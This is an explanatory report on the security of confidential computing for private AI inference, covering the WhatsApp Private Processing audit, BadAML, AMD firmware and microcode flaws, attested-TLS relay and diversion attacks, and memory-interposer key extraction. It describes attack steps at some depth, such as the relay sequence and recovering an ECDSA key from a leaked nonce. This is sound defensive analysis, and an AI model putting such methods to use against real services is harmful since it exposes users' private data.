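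The order in the last row of the table may be the easiest to carry out. In many services, the provider writes the app that checks the attestation, so a government could order the provider to send one customer an app that skips the check. This would require no change to the servers or chips. A customer can prevent this by using verification software from another company or by writing its own.

Outside scrutiny of the logs is also limited. NCC Group (2025) couldn't fully cover a component called T-Log in its audit of Google's Private AI Compute. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* explains part of the problem by noting that companies may not bother with openness because it costs them money and the return is unclear.

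Customers could depend less on the cloud operator by supplying their own firmware, since their own measurement of it would expose any substitution. Glaze favours this, but says that Microsoft tried it on Azure and too few customers wanted to maintain firmware. She estimates that it would cost a cloud provider at least $20 million to build and $1 million a year to maintain. Customer firmware wouldn't protect against a false certificate from the chip maker, because a machine with that certificate could copy the customer's measurement.

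ANSSI recommends that customers who consider their provider hostile switch to one they trust or use their own hardware in a controlled building. A ministry that keeps the server on its own premises doesn't need remote attestation to know which machine it is using, so a forged attestation quote would be of little use to an attacker. But the ministry would have to run a model whose weights it can obtain, usually a less capable open-weight one.

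## Does a valid attestation show what is really running?

Customers who send prompts to a cloud can't inspect the machine, so they depend on its attestation. But a confidential virtual machine receives settings, hardware descriptions and firmware that the attested measurement may not cover. An audit of WhatsApp's private AI service provides the best public evidence of how much this matters.

### The audit of WhatsApp's service

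WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so its owner, Meta, can't read them. To offer AI summaries anyway, Meta built Private Processing, which handles messages in confidential virtual machines on AMD processors with NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Before the launch, Meta hired Trail of Bits to look for weaknesses. Six consultants spent a total of 12 engineer-weeks on the review in February 2025, with full access to the source code and to working machines (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*).

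They assumed a strong attacker, a Meta insider with lasting physical access to the servers, but they didn't attempt physical attacks or review AMD's and NVIDIA's firmware. They also left out three kinds of attack that a state might well choose from: a chip maker planting a flaw, someone stealing a chip maker's root key, and Meta colluding with the companies that run its relay and transparency log.

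The consultants found no sign that Meta could see messages during processing or that the service kept them afterwards. They found 28 issues, eight of high severity. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 and partly fixed four. The eight it left open were of low or informational severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, a post from April 2026, opens with the statement that Meta has patched the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, but the full report lists two of the eight high-severity issues as only partly resolved.

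| High-severity weakness | What an attacker could do with it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Settings loaded after the measurement | Run their own code beside the approved software | Fixed |
| Unmeasured hardware tables | Read and change protected memory | Fixed |
| Patch level read from the report alone | Pass off outdated firmware as current | Fixed |
| No check of the GPU's attestation | Insert a false GPU that copies the data | Fixed |
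| Approvals accepted from test logs | Run software whose log entry nobody was watching | Fixed |
| Old attestations accepted | Go on using a key stolen once | Fixed |
| Any genuine AMD chip accepted | Use a key stolen from a chip elsewhere | Partly fixed |
| No reproducible build | Hide a backdoor in the finished program | Partly fixed |

Meta gave a reason for each issue it left open. For example, its fingerprint of a model's files covers their contents but not their names, so an insider could rename files and make the service load the wrong one. Meta replied that these files can't run code, and that its code reviews and access controls make the attack harder.

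### Settings and hardware tables from the host

When one of Meta's confidential virtual machines started, the host gave it a disk image with configuration files, which the measurement didn't cover. One file set environment variables, which are named values that programs read as they start. Some of these can make a program load extra code. An attacker on the host could add such a variable and a file of their own code, which would run with full privileges. The attestation would still be valid, so phones would connect and the attacker's code could copy every message.

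Meta now accepts only a fixed set of variables. Each value can have at most 50 characters and contain only letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes.

In a virtual machine, the hypervisor supplies the ACPI tables, which are the standard way for an operating system to learn what hardware it is running on. Some of these tables contain small programs in a language called AML. The operating system's kernel runs these programs, and they can read or write any address in memory. As with the VMware Tools flaw, this becomes serious only in a confidential virtual machine, where the kernel runs the host's program inside the protected boundary.

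Hess and colleagues confirmed the problem by describing a fake device to one of Meta's virtual machines. As the machine started, the device's setup routine wrote a value they chose to an address they chose. Meta then replaced its bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. The launch measurement now includes a fingerprint of the expected table, and the new bootloader checks the host's table against that fingerprint.

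The problem extends beyond Meta. Researchers in Japan had presented the attack at a security conference the year before the audit, in *AML Injection Attacks on Confidential VMs* (2024). The full study, *BadAML* (Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues, 2025), shows that a malicious host can run its own code inside both Linux and Windows confidential virtual machines without changing the attestation. Most earlier attacks depended on one kind of processor or one operating system, but BadAML does not, because nearly all of them support ACPI.

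Meyer (2026), in *Reproducing and mitigating BadAML*, reproduced the full BadAML attack on Contrast, a product that runs business software in confidential virtual machines. The published attack alters the first script that Linux runs at start-up, after the script has been loaded into protected memory, and gives the attacker full control of the machine. Meyer thinks the attack applies to most such products on sale.

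Contrast was vulnerable on AMD's SEV-SNP but not on Intel's TDX, according to Corgea's security advisory *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution*. TDX takes further measurements as the machine starts, and in Contrast these included the ACPI tables. A client can detect a doctored table by comparing these measurements with the expected values. So the same software could give a trustworthy attestation on Intel's chips and a misleading one on AMD's.

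Takekoshi and colleagues object that measuring the tables leaves open who would audit them, since they come from a cloud the customer doesn't trust. They instead propose a sandbox that restricts AML programs to unencrypted memory, which is all that legitimate ones need to control devices. In tests on 18 types of confidential virtual machine from AWS, Azure, Google and Oracle, covering both AMD and Intel, the sandbox stopped the attack every time and didn't interfere with normal tables. Each memory access by an AML program took 15% longer on Linux and 76% longer on Windows, but these accesses are few and mostly happen at start-up.

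The sandbox blocks every malicious table, including ones nobody has thought of yet, but it has been slow to reach users. Privasys (2026) proposed a similar block for the Linux kernel in April 2026, well over a year after the first public talk.

A transparency log doesn't help against either of these attacks, because the host has loaded exactly the software that the log lists.

### Patch levels and the secret behind them

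AMD's attestation reports come from the secure processor, a small separate processor on the same chip. Each report includes the version numbers of the chip's firmware, and WhatsApp's app refused machines whose reports listed old versions. But the firmware itself fills in those numbers, so an attacker who had taken over a machine through a bug in old firmware could enter the latest version number.

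AMD had planned for this by making the signing key depend on the version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain how. Each chip contains a secret root seed, which can be written *s*₂₅₅. The chip computes a chain of further seeds from it with a hash function *H*:

*s*ᵢ₋₁ = *H*(*s*ᵢ)

In simplified form, firmware with version number *v* receives only *s*ᵥ and derives its signing key from that. A hash is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Firmware at version 12 can therefore work out the seeds for versions 11, 10 and so on, but not for version 13. (The real design links three such chains, for the bootloader, the SEV-SNP firmware and the processor's microcode.)

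AMD issues a separate certificate for each firmware version's key, and the certificate states the version. Meta fixed the problem by checking that the version in the certificate matches the one in the report. Old firmware can still put a false version number in its report, but it can't sign the report with that version's key.

The repair works only while the root seed stays secret. In May 2026 Shen and Qin showed that software alone could extract it from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD server chips with SEV-SNP. A flaw in how the chip decrypts its firmware let them run their own code on the secure processor. AMD had mentioned this flaw in a 2021 bulletin without technical details, and nobody had shown publicly that it was exploitable. Shen and Qin then found that AMD had blocked software from reading the fuses that hold the chip's secrets but had not properly blocked it from writing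 to them, which was enough to recover the seed.

Anyone with the seed can compute the key for every firmware version, including versions that AMD hasn't released yet. They can then forge a report that passes Meta's improved check, and a firmware update can't prevent this because it doesn't change the seed.

The attacker needs control of the host and a way to rewrite the firmware stored on the motherboard, for example through the server's remote-management controller. UNC3886 already had control of the host when it took over its victims' hypervisors. Hess and colleagues had advised Meta in 2025 to accept only chips newer than Milan, because other researchers had cheaply extracted Milan's keys by disturbing the chip's voltage. Unlike that attack, the new one doesn't require physical access to the machine.

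### Flaws beneath the measured software

Microcode is the set of low-level instructions that determines how a processor carries out each command in a program. AMD corrects it with signed patches, and a processor should refuse any patch without AMD's signature. Google researchers found a way around this signature check (CVE-2024-56161) and reported it to AMD on 25 September 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025).

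A digital signature normally covers a short hash of a file, so it is safe only if nobody can make a second file with the same hash. AMD used a different function, CMAC, according to a post on the Openwall security mailing list when Google released the details in March 2025 (Openwall, 2025). CMAC is a checksum that depends on a key and offers no protection against someone who knows the key. Every processor must contain the key to check patches. An attacker who extracts it from one processor can make a malicious patch with the same checksum as a genuine one, and AMD's signature will be valid for both.

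With such a patch, an administrator on the host could change how the processor behaves while it runs a confidential virtual machine, and the launch measurement would stay the same. AMD accepts that the flaw could make a SEV-SNP machine lose both confidentiality and integrity, and rates its severity 7.2 out of 10. The bulletin from AMD (2025) added the latest processors, Zen 5, in April 2025, and Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-56161* lists every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected.

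The full fix is a BIOS update, which each server's manufacturer has to distribute and each operator has to install. A customer can confirm that the operator has installed it only by checking the patch level in the attestation. WhatsApp's app got this check wrong, and on Milan chips the check now also depends on nobody having extracted the root seed.

Two more attacks target the way AMD separates one machine's memory from another's. *RMPocalypse* (2025) defeats the table that keeps the hypervisor out of a confidential virtual machine's memory, and it works on all AMD processors that support SEV-SNP. Tom's Hardware reports that in Fabricked, an attack presented at a 2026 security conference, a malicious host misdirects memory traffic inside the processor during start-up. Fabricked needs no physical access, succeeded every time in the researchers' tests, and can forge attestation reports.

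Since early 2025, researchers have published at least four ways to bypass AMD's SEV-SNP using only software, in addition to BadAML. These four provide little evidence about whether Intel's TDX has comparable flaws.

### From source code to measurement

When the auditors began examining Meta's service, outsiders couldn't rebuild the measured software from its source code, which was also true of Apple's service. A developer compiled the bootloader by hand, and the build system fetched the finished file from internal storage.

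Hess and colleagues describe how one engineer could have abused this. The bootloader checks the 32-byte fingerprints of the files it is about to load. During a routine update, the engineer replaces it with a version that compares only the first four bytes, so its measurement enters the public log in the normal way. The altered bootloader passes ordinary tests. The engineer then generates variants of a malicious start-up file until one has the right first four bytes. That takes about 4.3 billion (2³²) attempts, which is feasible on an ordinary computer. Matching all 32 bytes would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, which no computer could complete.

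The auditors thought it very unlikely that anyone, including Meta's own security staff, would ever discover such a change. An intruder with the engineer's credentials could have made the same change, and the BRICKSTORM campaign shows that state groups look for developers' email and source code.

Meta has since automated its builds and now records every component in them. It also moved its model server to vLLM, an open-source program. These changes make tampering harder to hide from Meta's own staff, but outsiders still can't rebuild the complete image and check it against the log. The auditors also asked Meta to commit to a maximum delay between logging an image and publishing it, similar to Apple's 90-day limit.

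Meta left a weakness in the log itself unfixed. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, signs each edition of the log, but nothing ties one edition to the one before. Cloudflare and Meta could together rewrite the log's history, and outsiders would notice only if they compared every edition they had saved. Meta answered that two separate companies would have to cooperate. That is a real obstacle for an insider at Meta, but a smaller one for the US government, which could serve an order on each company.

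### What customers of the big clouds can check

Meta runs its own servers, but a smaller AI company would more likely rent confidential virtual machines from AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure. What the company can verify depends partly on the provider.

The clearest difference between the providers is in the firmware that starts the virtual machine, which Sardar reported outsiders can rebuild at AWS but not at Google or Microsoft. An AWS customer can therefore trace that part of the measurement back to source code, while a Google or Microsoft customer who saw a new measurement would have no source code to compare it with.

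Rebuilding the firmware doesn't show what the host later passes to it. Takekoshi and colleagues identify two channels through which Azure's host sends configuration data to a virtual machine, and a similar channel in QEMU, the open-source software that Meta and Contrast both use. They consider such channels essential to flexible configuration and hard to turn off. In their 2024 talk, they described relying on firmware from an untrusted cloud as a basic problem that will take a long time to solve.

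A company that rents the machine and supplies its own kernel can install the AML sandbox itself, whichever cloud it uses. The law firm only sends prompts, so it can't do this, but it can ask its AI provider whether the measurement covers the host's tables, whether the kernel restricts them, and whether outsiders can rebuild the firmware.

### Whether one gap is enough

Trail of Bits attributes the issues in WhatsApp's service to gaps in implementation and deployment, and concludes that they "weren't fundamental flaws in the TEE model." In its view, TEEs can support private AI features if the engineering is rigorous enough. But even if the TEE model is sound, a single gap in implementation or deployment is enough for a state attacker.

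The auditors are right that, within what they examined, Meta could repair the settings, the tables and the patch check without giving up the TEE or redesigning the service. But the review excluded AMD's firmware, and Meta could not have prevented the microcode flaw or the extraction of Milan's seed. Those faults are in a particular product and don't prove that every TEE must fail, but they still put customers at risk if their prompts go to an affected machine.

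The reply gains force from the number of things that have to go right. Trail of Bits itself says that security in these systems depends on "getting hundreds of details right". If there were 200 such details, and engineers got each one right 99% of the time, the chance of having no gap at all would be

0.99^200 ≈ 13%.

An audit improves those odds but can't find every flaw. A second review of WhatsApp's service, described in NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), began at about the same time and found 21 issues. heise online's *Writing Help* puts the two reviews' total at 49. Two competent teams each found more than 20 problems, so there were probably others that both missed. A state operation in RAND's second-highest class has 100 specialists for a year, or about 5,200 person-weeks, which is more than 400 times the effort Trail of Bits could put in.

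Software gaps also weaken the statistical protection that designs like Apple's offer. An attacker who has captured ten of 10,000 nodes sees a thousandth of the traffic. But every node runs the same software, so an attacker who controls the provider's hypervisors and knows of one unmeasured input could exploit that input on every node.

An attacker who finds a gap must also reach the host and use the gap before it closes. Meta's approvals for its virtual machine images now expire after three weeks, so an attacker can't keep returning to an old image with a known bug. An intruder who waits on the host for a year, as the BRICKSTORM group did, would need a gap that survives every new release. Unmeasured inputs are the most likely to survive, because a new release normally receives data from the host in the same way as the old one.

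The reply is therefore the stronger argument when the attacker is a state. A valid attestation is good evidence against a curious administrator or an ordinary criminal, who would have to discover a new flaw or exploit a known one before the operator fixed it. Against a group that has the resources to search for flaws and save them for later, it is reliable only where the design blocks whole categories of input, as the AML sandbox does.

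## Does attestation show which machine the client is talking to?

Even if a service's measurement covers everything that affects its software, the law firm still has to know that the attested machine is the one at the other end of its encrypted connection. If an impostor can pass along a genuine attestation from another machine, all the firm's checks will succeed and the contract will go to the impostor.

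### Putting an attestation into a TLS connection

In the earlier example, the law firm encrypted its contract directly to a key named in the quote. Other services use TLS and put the attestation in the messages that set up the connection, which is called attested TLS.

A TLS connection begins with a handshake. The client sends a random number, its TLS nonce, and a value *g*^*x*, where *x* is secret. The server answers with *g*^*y*. Both sides can now compute *g*^(*xy*), which an eavesdropper can't, and they use it to derive keys for the rest of the handshake. The client doesn't yet know who sent *g*^*y*, so the server sends a certificate containing its public key and signs the messages exchanged so far with the matching private key. After the server's last handshake message, both sides derive another key, the application key, to encrypt the real data.

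In attested TLS, the certificate also carries a quote. Cocos AI, a platform that runs AI programs in confidential virtual machines, has documented its version in detail. According to Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, the client first sends a separate 64-byte nonce for the attestation. The software in the TEE makes a new key pair for the connection and asks the hardware to sign a quote containing

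SHA3-512(public key ‖ nonce),

where ‖ means that one value follows the other. The client computes the same hash and compares the two. The nonce shows that the quote is new, and the public key shows which key the TEE made.

### Replaying an old attestation

The WhatsApp audit found that Meta's attestations contained no fresh value from the client (issue TOB-WAPI-7), so a phone couldn't tell a new attestation from an old one. An attacker who once stole a TEE's private TLS key could have kept it with the matching attestation and used both to impersonate the TEE indefinitely, even after Meta repaired the original breach.

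Meta fixed this by including the client's TLS nonce in each attestation. A phone chooses a new nonce for every connection, so an old attestation no longer matches.

### Relaying a fresh one

A nonce doesn't stop an attacker who forwards it to a genuine machine and returns the answer. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, call this a relay attack. Suppose that the quote contains only the TLS nonce, and that an impostor controls a router between the law firm and its AI provider:

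1. The firm's software sends its nonce and *g*^*x* towards the provider, and the impostor intercepts them.
2. The impostor opens a separate connection to the provider's genuine TEE, using the firm's nonce but its own key-exchange value.
3. The TEE returns a quote that contains the firm's nonce.
4. The impostor sends this quote to the firm, together with its own public key and key-exchange value.
5. The firm finds genuine hardware, the right measurement and the right nonce, so it sends the contract. The impostor can read it, because the firm has agreed its encryption keys with the impostor.

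The attacker needs only a position in the network, not a stolen key or a flaw in the TEE. The Salt Typhoon intruders held such positions in several telephone companies.

If the quote also covers the TEE's public key, as it does in Cocos AI, step 4 fails. The firm expects a signature made with the matching private key, which the impostor doesn't have. An impostor who steals that key can carry out the attack, but has to be in the network path when the firm connects. The key only signs the handshake, so it can't be used to decrypt traffic recorded earlier.

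How long a stolen key stays useful depends on the design. Cocos AI makes a new key for each connection, so an attacker would have to extract it before the client gave up waiting. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) classes some other designs as having a long-lived link between attestation and key.

 In such a design, a thief who has stolen the key once can go on using it until the service replaces it.

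### Seven ways to tie the quote to the connection

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet tested seven choices of what to put in the quote. They used ProVerif, a program that checks a protocol for attacks on the assumption that the ciphers themselves are unbreakable. In simplified form, the property they wanted was

client(*e*, *k*₁) and server(*e*, *k*₂) ⇒ *k*₁ = *k*₂,

where *e* is the attestation and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the secrets that the client and the TEE hold for their connections. If both ends use the same attestation, they should also share the same secret. In the relay attack they don't, because the firm shares one secret with the impostor and the TEE shares a different one.

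They tested this for three secrets: *g*^(*xy*), the client's handshake key and the client's application key. A design that passes for a later secret also passes for the earlier ones. The table combines these results with the list of systems in Sardar (2026), *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (a draft submitted to the IETF) and a September update. An early exporter is a value that both sides can compute from the client's first message.

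| What the quote contains | Where it appears | Strongest secret tied to the quote |
|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's original white paper | None |
| Separate attestation nonce | No system named | None |
| Early exporter | No system named | *g*^(*xy*) |
| Server's public key | No system named | None |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No system named | *g*^(*xy*) |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Cocos AI, Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's updated specification | None |
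| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An IETF draft, since withdrawn | *g*^(*xy*) |

All seven allow relay attacks. The researchers also propose changing the server's signature to tie the quote to the handshake key. But without further assumptions, it seems that nothing sent during the handshake can tie the quote to the application key, because that key depends on messages sent after the quote.

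ProVerif found the attack on Cocos AI after the researchers gave the attacker the private key, so the "None" beside Cocos AI doesn't mean that anyone on the network can attack it. Miladinovic and colleagues accept the result but point out that their protocol is secure if the key never leaves the TEE.

### How an attacker could get the private key

The public record of the Cocos AI flaw, *CVE-2026-33697*, covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel hardware and rates the severity at 7.5 out of 10. A summary by the security company OffSeq, also titled *CVE-2026-33697*, says the attacker needs physical access or an advanced side-channel attack to obtain the key.

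Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet add to that list bugs in the code that handles the key, and systems that deliver the key to the TEE from outside, where someone else may hold a copy. The September update of *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) adds poor randomness. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success. If software in a TEE made its TLS key from such numbers, an attacker might be able to guess the key without reading the TEE's memory. The paper doesn't claim that this has happened in any particular product.

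Sardar also compares the 7.5 with lower scores for hardware attacks, such as 5.9 for Fabricked, and concludes that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores are weak evidence for that, since his comparison omits AMD's microcode flaw, which scored 7.2, and has no scores for two physical attacks because they never received CVE numbers.

### Later findings and Meta's position

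By September 2026, the researchers' list of published records had grown to 14, although three describe the original Cocos AI flaw. Two newer advisories for Cocos AI scored 9.1. One for Contrast, the product on which Meyer reproduced BadAML, was rated between 9.0 and 10.0. Privasys published seven advisories in four days and moved two of its software libraries to post-handshake attestation.

In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108268* (2026) reported another flaw in a Privasys product, with a score of 9.1. The quote covered the public key and the client's nonce but nothing specific to the TLS session. As with Cocos AI, the attacker needs the TEE's private TLS key. Privasys has fixed the flaw. The two scores come from different versions of the rating system, so the gap between 7.5 and 9.1 doesn't show that the Privasys flaw was more dangerous.

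It is less clear whether the relay would have worked against Meta's service without a stolen key. In July and August the researchers listed the service as using only the TLS nonce, which would have allowed it. The WhatsApp audit gives some reason to doubt that listing. Its replay finding involved a stolen key, which an attacker wouldn't have needed if the attestations hadn't been tied to a key. The researchers worked from Meta's white paper, which may have left out part of the check.

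The September update moved Meta to the table row for a nonce and public key, citing an updated specification, but still called it vulnerable. With that design, an attacker would need the private key. Sardar writes in a talk abstract, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, that "the vendors" have acknowledged the relay attacks. However, the timeline in the September update names Cocos AI, Privasys and Edgeless Systems (the maker of Contrast) and records no reply from Meta.

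Trail of Bits didn't find the relay attack when it audited WhatsApp's service, though its recommendation did stop replay, a different attack. Miladinovic and colleagues note that the audit used no formal methods. A tester looking for coding mistakes could easily miss a weakness in the order of the messages.

### Diversion to another genuine machine

In a diversion attack, the client reaches a real TEE running the right software, but on the wrong machine. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) identifies this weakness in Intel's RA-TLS and in an IETF draft that its authors later withdrew. In both designs, the attestation replaces the ordinary web certificate, so the client learns what software the server runs but loses the usual evidence of whose server it is.

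Sardar (2025) distinguishes diversion to another data centre from diversion within a single data centre. The second may not need control of the network if the cloud provider cooperates, as in the attack Glaze discusses on deeglaze.

Diversion is harmless if the other machine is as well protected as the intended one. *TEE Anchor* (2026) treats it as a threat only when the attacker can physically attack the machine that receives the connection. A state could buy a suitable server, run the provider's published software on it and redirect the law firm's connection there. The server would produce a genuine quote containing its own public key, so including the key wouldn't reveal the diversion.

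Before version 1.16.0, Contrast accepted a valid report with the expected measurements from any machine (OffSeq, *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks*, 2026). To exploit this, an attacker had to intercept the traffic and either forge reports or extract secrets from one TEE machine they physically controlled. WhatsApp had a similar weakness because it accepted any genuine AMD chip.

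Keeping an ordinary certificate check alongside the attestation would make diversion harder. The attacker would also need a certificate in the provider's name and its private key, which UNC3886 obtained from one victim's firewall. In *TEE Anchor*, the client instead checks which organisation holds the machine. This stops both diversion and relay if that organisation can prevent physical attacks and nobody can steal the key in any other way, such as through a bug that leaks it.

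### Attesting before the connection

Anjuna, a company that sells confidential computing software, argues that headlines about the flaw went too far. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, accepts the research but points out that the attacks leave the hardware's root of trust intact. The attestations in these attacks are genuine, and the flaw is in how the protocols connect them to TLS.

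He recommends a different order, in which a verifier first attests each TEE and then releases a shared secret only to those that pass. The two ends use this secret to set up their private connection, so a relay that never received it can't take part.

Giving a secret only to machines that pass attestation works against an impostor with no TEE, but Van Lare goes too far when he says that diversion "stops being possible". The machine in a diversion attack is a genuine TEE running the right software, so it can pass attestation and receive the secret unless the verifier also checks which machine it is. The verifier must also deliver the secret safely. If it encrypts the secret to a key in the attestation, a thief with the matching private key can read it. The method suits a company connecting its own servers better than a public service, which would need to set up a secret with every customer.

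### Attesting after the handshake

Sardar and several co-authors propose completing an ordinary TLS handshake before attestation. Sardar, using his middle name, and a co-author describe the next steps in slides for an IETF meeting (Usama and Tiru, 2026). The client sends a request through the encrypted connection, and the server answers with a certificate, a signature and the attestation evidence.

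By then the application key exists, so the evidence can include a value derived from the finished connection. If an impostor relays the request to a genuine TEE, the TEE's evidence will contain the value for its connection with the impostor, and the law firm will see that it doesn't match the value for its own connection. Stealing the private TLS key no longer helps, because that key can't make the hardware sign a different value. The client can also ask for new evidence later in a long session without reconnecting.

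Sardar believes this can tie the evidence to the application key, but the formal analysis was still under way according to his talk abstract. The proposal also has the practical drawback that an app could use the connection before the attestation has passed. In November 2025, Paul Wouters asked how to prevent this, according to the chat record in IETF's *SEAT*. The law firm's software would have to hold back the contract until the attestation passed, and a programming mistake could send it too early. When attestation happens during the handshake, a failed check can stop the connection before the software sends the contract.

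None of these designs stops the thief with a stolen attestation key. That thief can sign a quote containing any session value, so everything the firm checks would again match.

The IETF's SEAT working group is developing a standard for attested TLS. The charter circulated by the IETF calls for a protocol that allows fresh evidence for each connection, and for formal analysis alongside the specification. It also forbids changes to existing TLS messages, which may rule out the researchers' fix to the server's signature.

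In late October 2026, the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* listed only one adopted document, on security goals and use cases. The two main protocol proposals, one for attestation during the handshake and one for attestation after it, were still individual drafts. Sardar's analysis found versions 4 and 6 of the first proposal vulnerable to relay attacks, and version 7 came out on 20 September. Sardar has a stake in the outcome because he co-wrote the rival proposal, but other participants have reproduced his results. Providers that want protection against relay attacks today have to choose a design before the IETF does, as Privasys did.

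## Can physical access to the servers be ruled out?

An attacker with a stolen attestation key can pass most of the checks described so far. In 2025 two teams of researchers showed that someone who can open a server can steal such a key cheaply. They used interposers, small circuits that sit between a memory module and its slot and record or alter the traffic. The risk to the law firm depends on how well its provider guards the servers and whether the firm's software can distinguish a guarded server from one in somebody's laboratory.

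### Three attacks on server memory

Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham built the interposer for their attack, Battering RAM, for less than 50 euros. It makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, a technique called aliasing, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address that the processor lets them use. An earlier attack from KU Leuven, BadRAM, led Intel and AMD to issue software fixes, and Intel's firmware checks for aliases before it turns on confidential computing. As Shen and Qin note, Battering RAM evades start-up checks because the interposer can behave normally until the checks are over.

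WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, uses an interposer to record encrypted traffic without altering it. The researchers then work out what some of it means from repeated patterns. Much the same team later extended the method to DDR5, the newer generation of server memory, and called the result TEE.fail.

| Attack | Memory | Processors | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
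| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Third-generation Intel Xeon; AMD's design is also exposed | The ability to read and change memory protected by SGX |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Third-generation Intel Xeon | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Recent Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 | The Intel key that certifies attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |

The published timings are hard to compare. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that WireTap extracted a key within 45 minutes, while *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) repeats a press figure of three minutes for TEE.fail. The shorter time can hardly include opening the server, fitting the interposer and restarting, so a data centre's staff would probably have much longer than three minutes to notice the attack.

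*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), a summary by the researchers behind the attack, gives no timing but does discuss cost. Earlier work had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000. The researchers say a hobbyist can build their version for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. A state could always have paid the higher price, so the saving matters less to an intelligence service than to a criminal. Still, a service could now equip many agents and abandon the equipment if necessary. The published setup also needs a logic analyser, a laboratory instrument whose presence beside a server rack would be hard to explain, though a well-funded group could presumably build something smaller.

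A real attacker using TEE.fail would need control of the host, as UNC3886 had, as well as physical access. The researchers' equipment could monitor only one of the machine's 16 memory channels, so they modified the operating-system kernel to place the data they wanted on that channel. They also used the kernel to pause the protected program at the right moments.

### From repeated ciphertext to a signing key

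Server processors encrypt memory with AES-XTS, which uses the memory address as an input, so the same data produces different ciphertext at different addresses. At any one address, however, the same data always produces the same ciphertext until the encryption key changes. This deterministic encryption lets someone watching the memory traffic build a dictionary of which ciphertext stands for which data.

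Such a dictionary is little use for reading the law firm's contract. AES-XTS encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, each with 2¹²⁸ possible values, and most parts of a contract will never recur at the same address. The method works when data can take only a few values, as happens when software creates a digital signature.

Intel's quotes use the ECDSA signature algorithm. For every signature, the software picks a fresh random number, called a nonce. Unlike the client's nonce, which travels with the request, this one must stay secret. The software processes it in pieces of a few bits and fetches an entry from a small table for each piece. With 4-bit pieces, the table has 16 entries, and a 256-bit nonce takes 64 fetches. Once the attackers have the ciphertexts for those 16 entries, they can recognise each fetch as it crosses to memory. The 64 fetches together reveal the nonce, so the attackers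 need to observe only one signature.

The nonce then gives away the signing key. In ECDSA, the signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*, where

*s* = (*h* + *r* × *d*) / *k*.

Here *h* is the hash of the signed message, *d* is the private key and *k* is the nonce. All the arithmetic is modulo a large number *n*, and division means multiplying by an inverse modulo *n*. Anyone who has the message and its signature knows *h*, *r* and *s*. That leaves two unknowns in one equation. If the attacker also learns *k*, they can rearrange it:

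*d* = (*s* × *k* − *h*) / *r*.

Take a toy case with *n* = 23, *h* = 10, *r* = 5 and *s* = 15. If the memory traffic shows that the nonce was 3, the private key is

*d* = (15 × 3 − 10) / 5 = 35 / 5 = 7.

Signing the same hash with that key and nonce gives (10 + 5 × 7) / 3 = 15, which matches *s*. With a modulus this small, an attacker could try all 22 possible nonces and check each resulting key against the public key. In a real system *n* is close to 2²⁵⁶, so an attacker cannot feasibly guess the nonce and needs the leak from memory.

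Careful programming doesn't prevent this kind of leak. Cryptographic libraries often use constant-time code so that running time reveals nothing about the secret. Chuang and colleagues still recovered signing keys from the constant-time ECDSA code in OpenSSL, a widely used library, running inside an AMD confidential virtual machine. The machine had a Zen 5 processor with AMD's Ciphertext Hiding, which keeps a hostile hypervisor from seeing the encrypted memory but doesn't stop someone from reading the wires.

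On Intel machines, the researchers extracted the provisioning certification key, which sits one step above the attestation key in the chain. With it they could certify their own attestation keys and sign quotes for any software on any computer. The machine they took it from was fully patched and had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so the law firm could accept a forged quote even if it refused every outdated server.

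The same forgery undermines GPU attestation, because it let the researchers present a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. They tested this on dstack, the toolkit from Phala, whose private inference service appeared in the first example. Two applications passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection. One hosted programming notebooks. The other was a front end for a language model, so that test is the closest published demonstration of the attack on the law firm.

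An attacker can also skip attestation and steal a service's own secrets. Chuang and colleagues did this to Secret, a blockchain network in which every server holds the same master key inside an SGX enclave. They extracted one server's private key from memory and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data. A private inference service that used one decryption key for its fleet would have the same weakness. If each server has its own key, as in Apple's design, an attacker with one key can read only the requests encrypted to that server.

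### What Intel and AMD exclude

Neither Intel nor AMD treats these attacks as flaws it has to fix. In a statement on WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) said that interposers were outside the protection its memory encryption offers, and that it had said so in 2021. It therefore wouldn't issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position on that later attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

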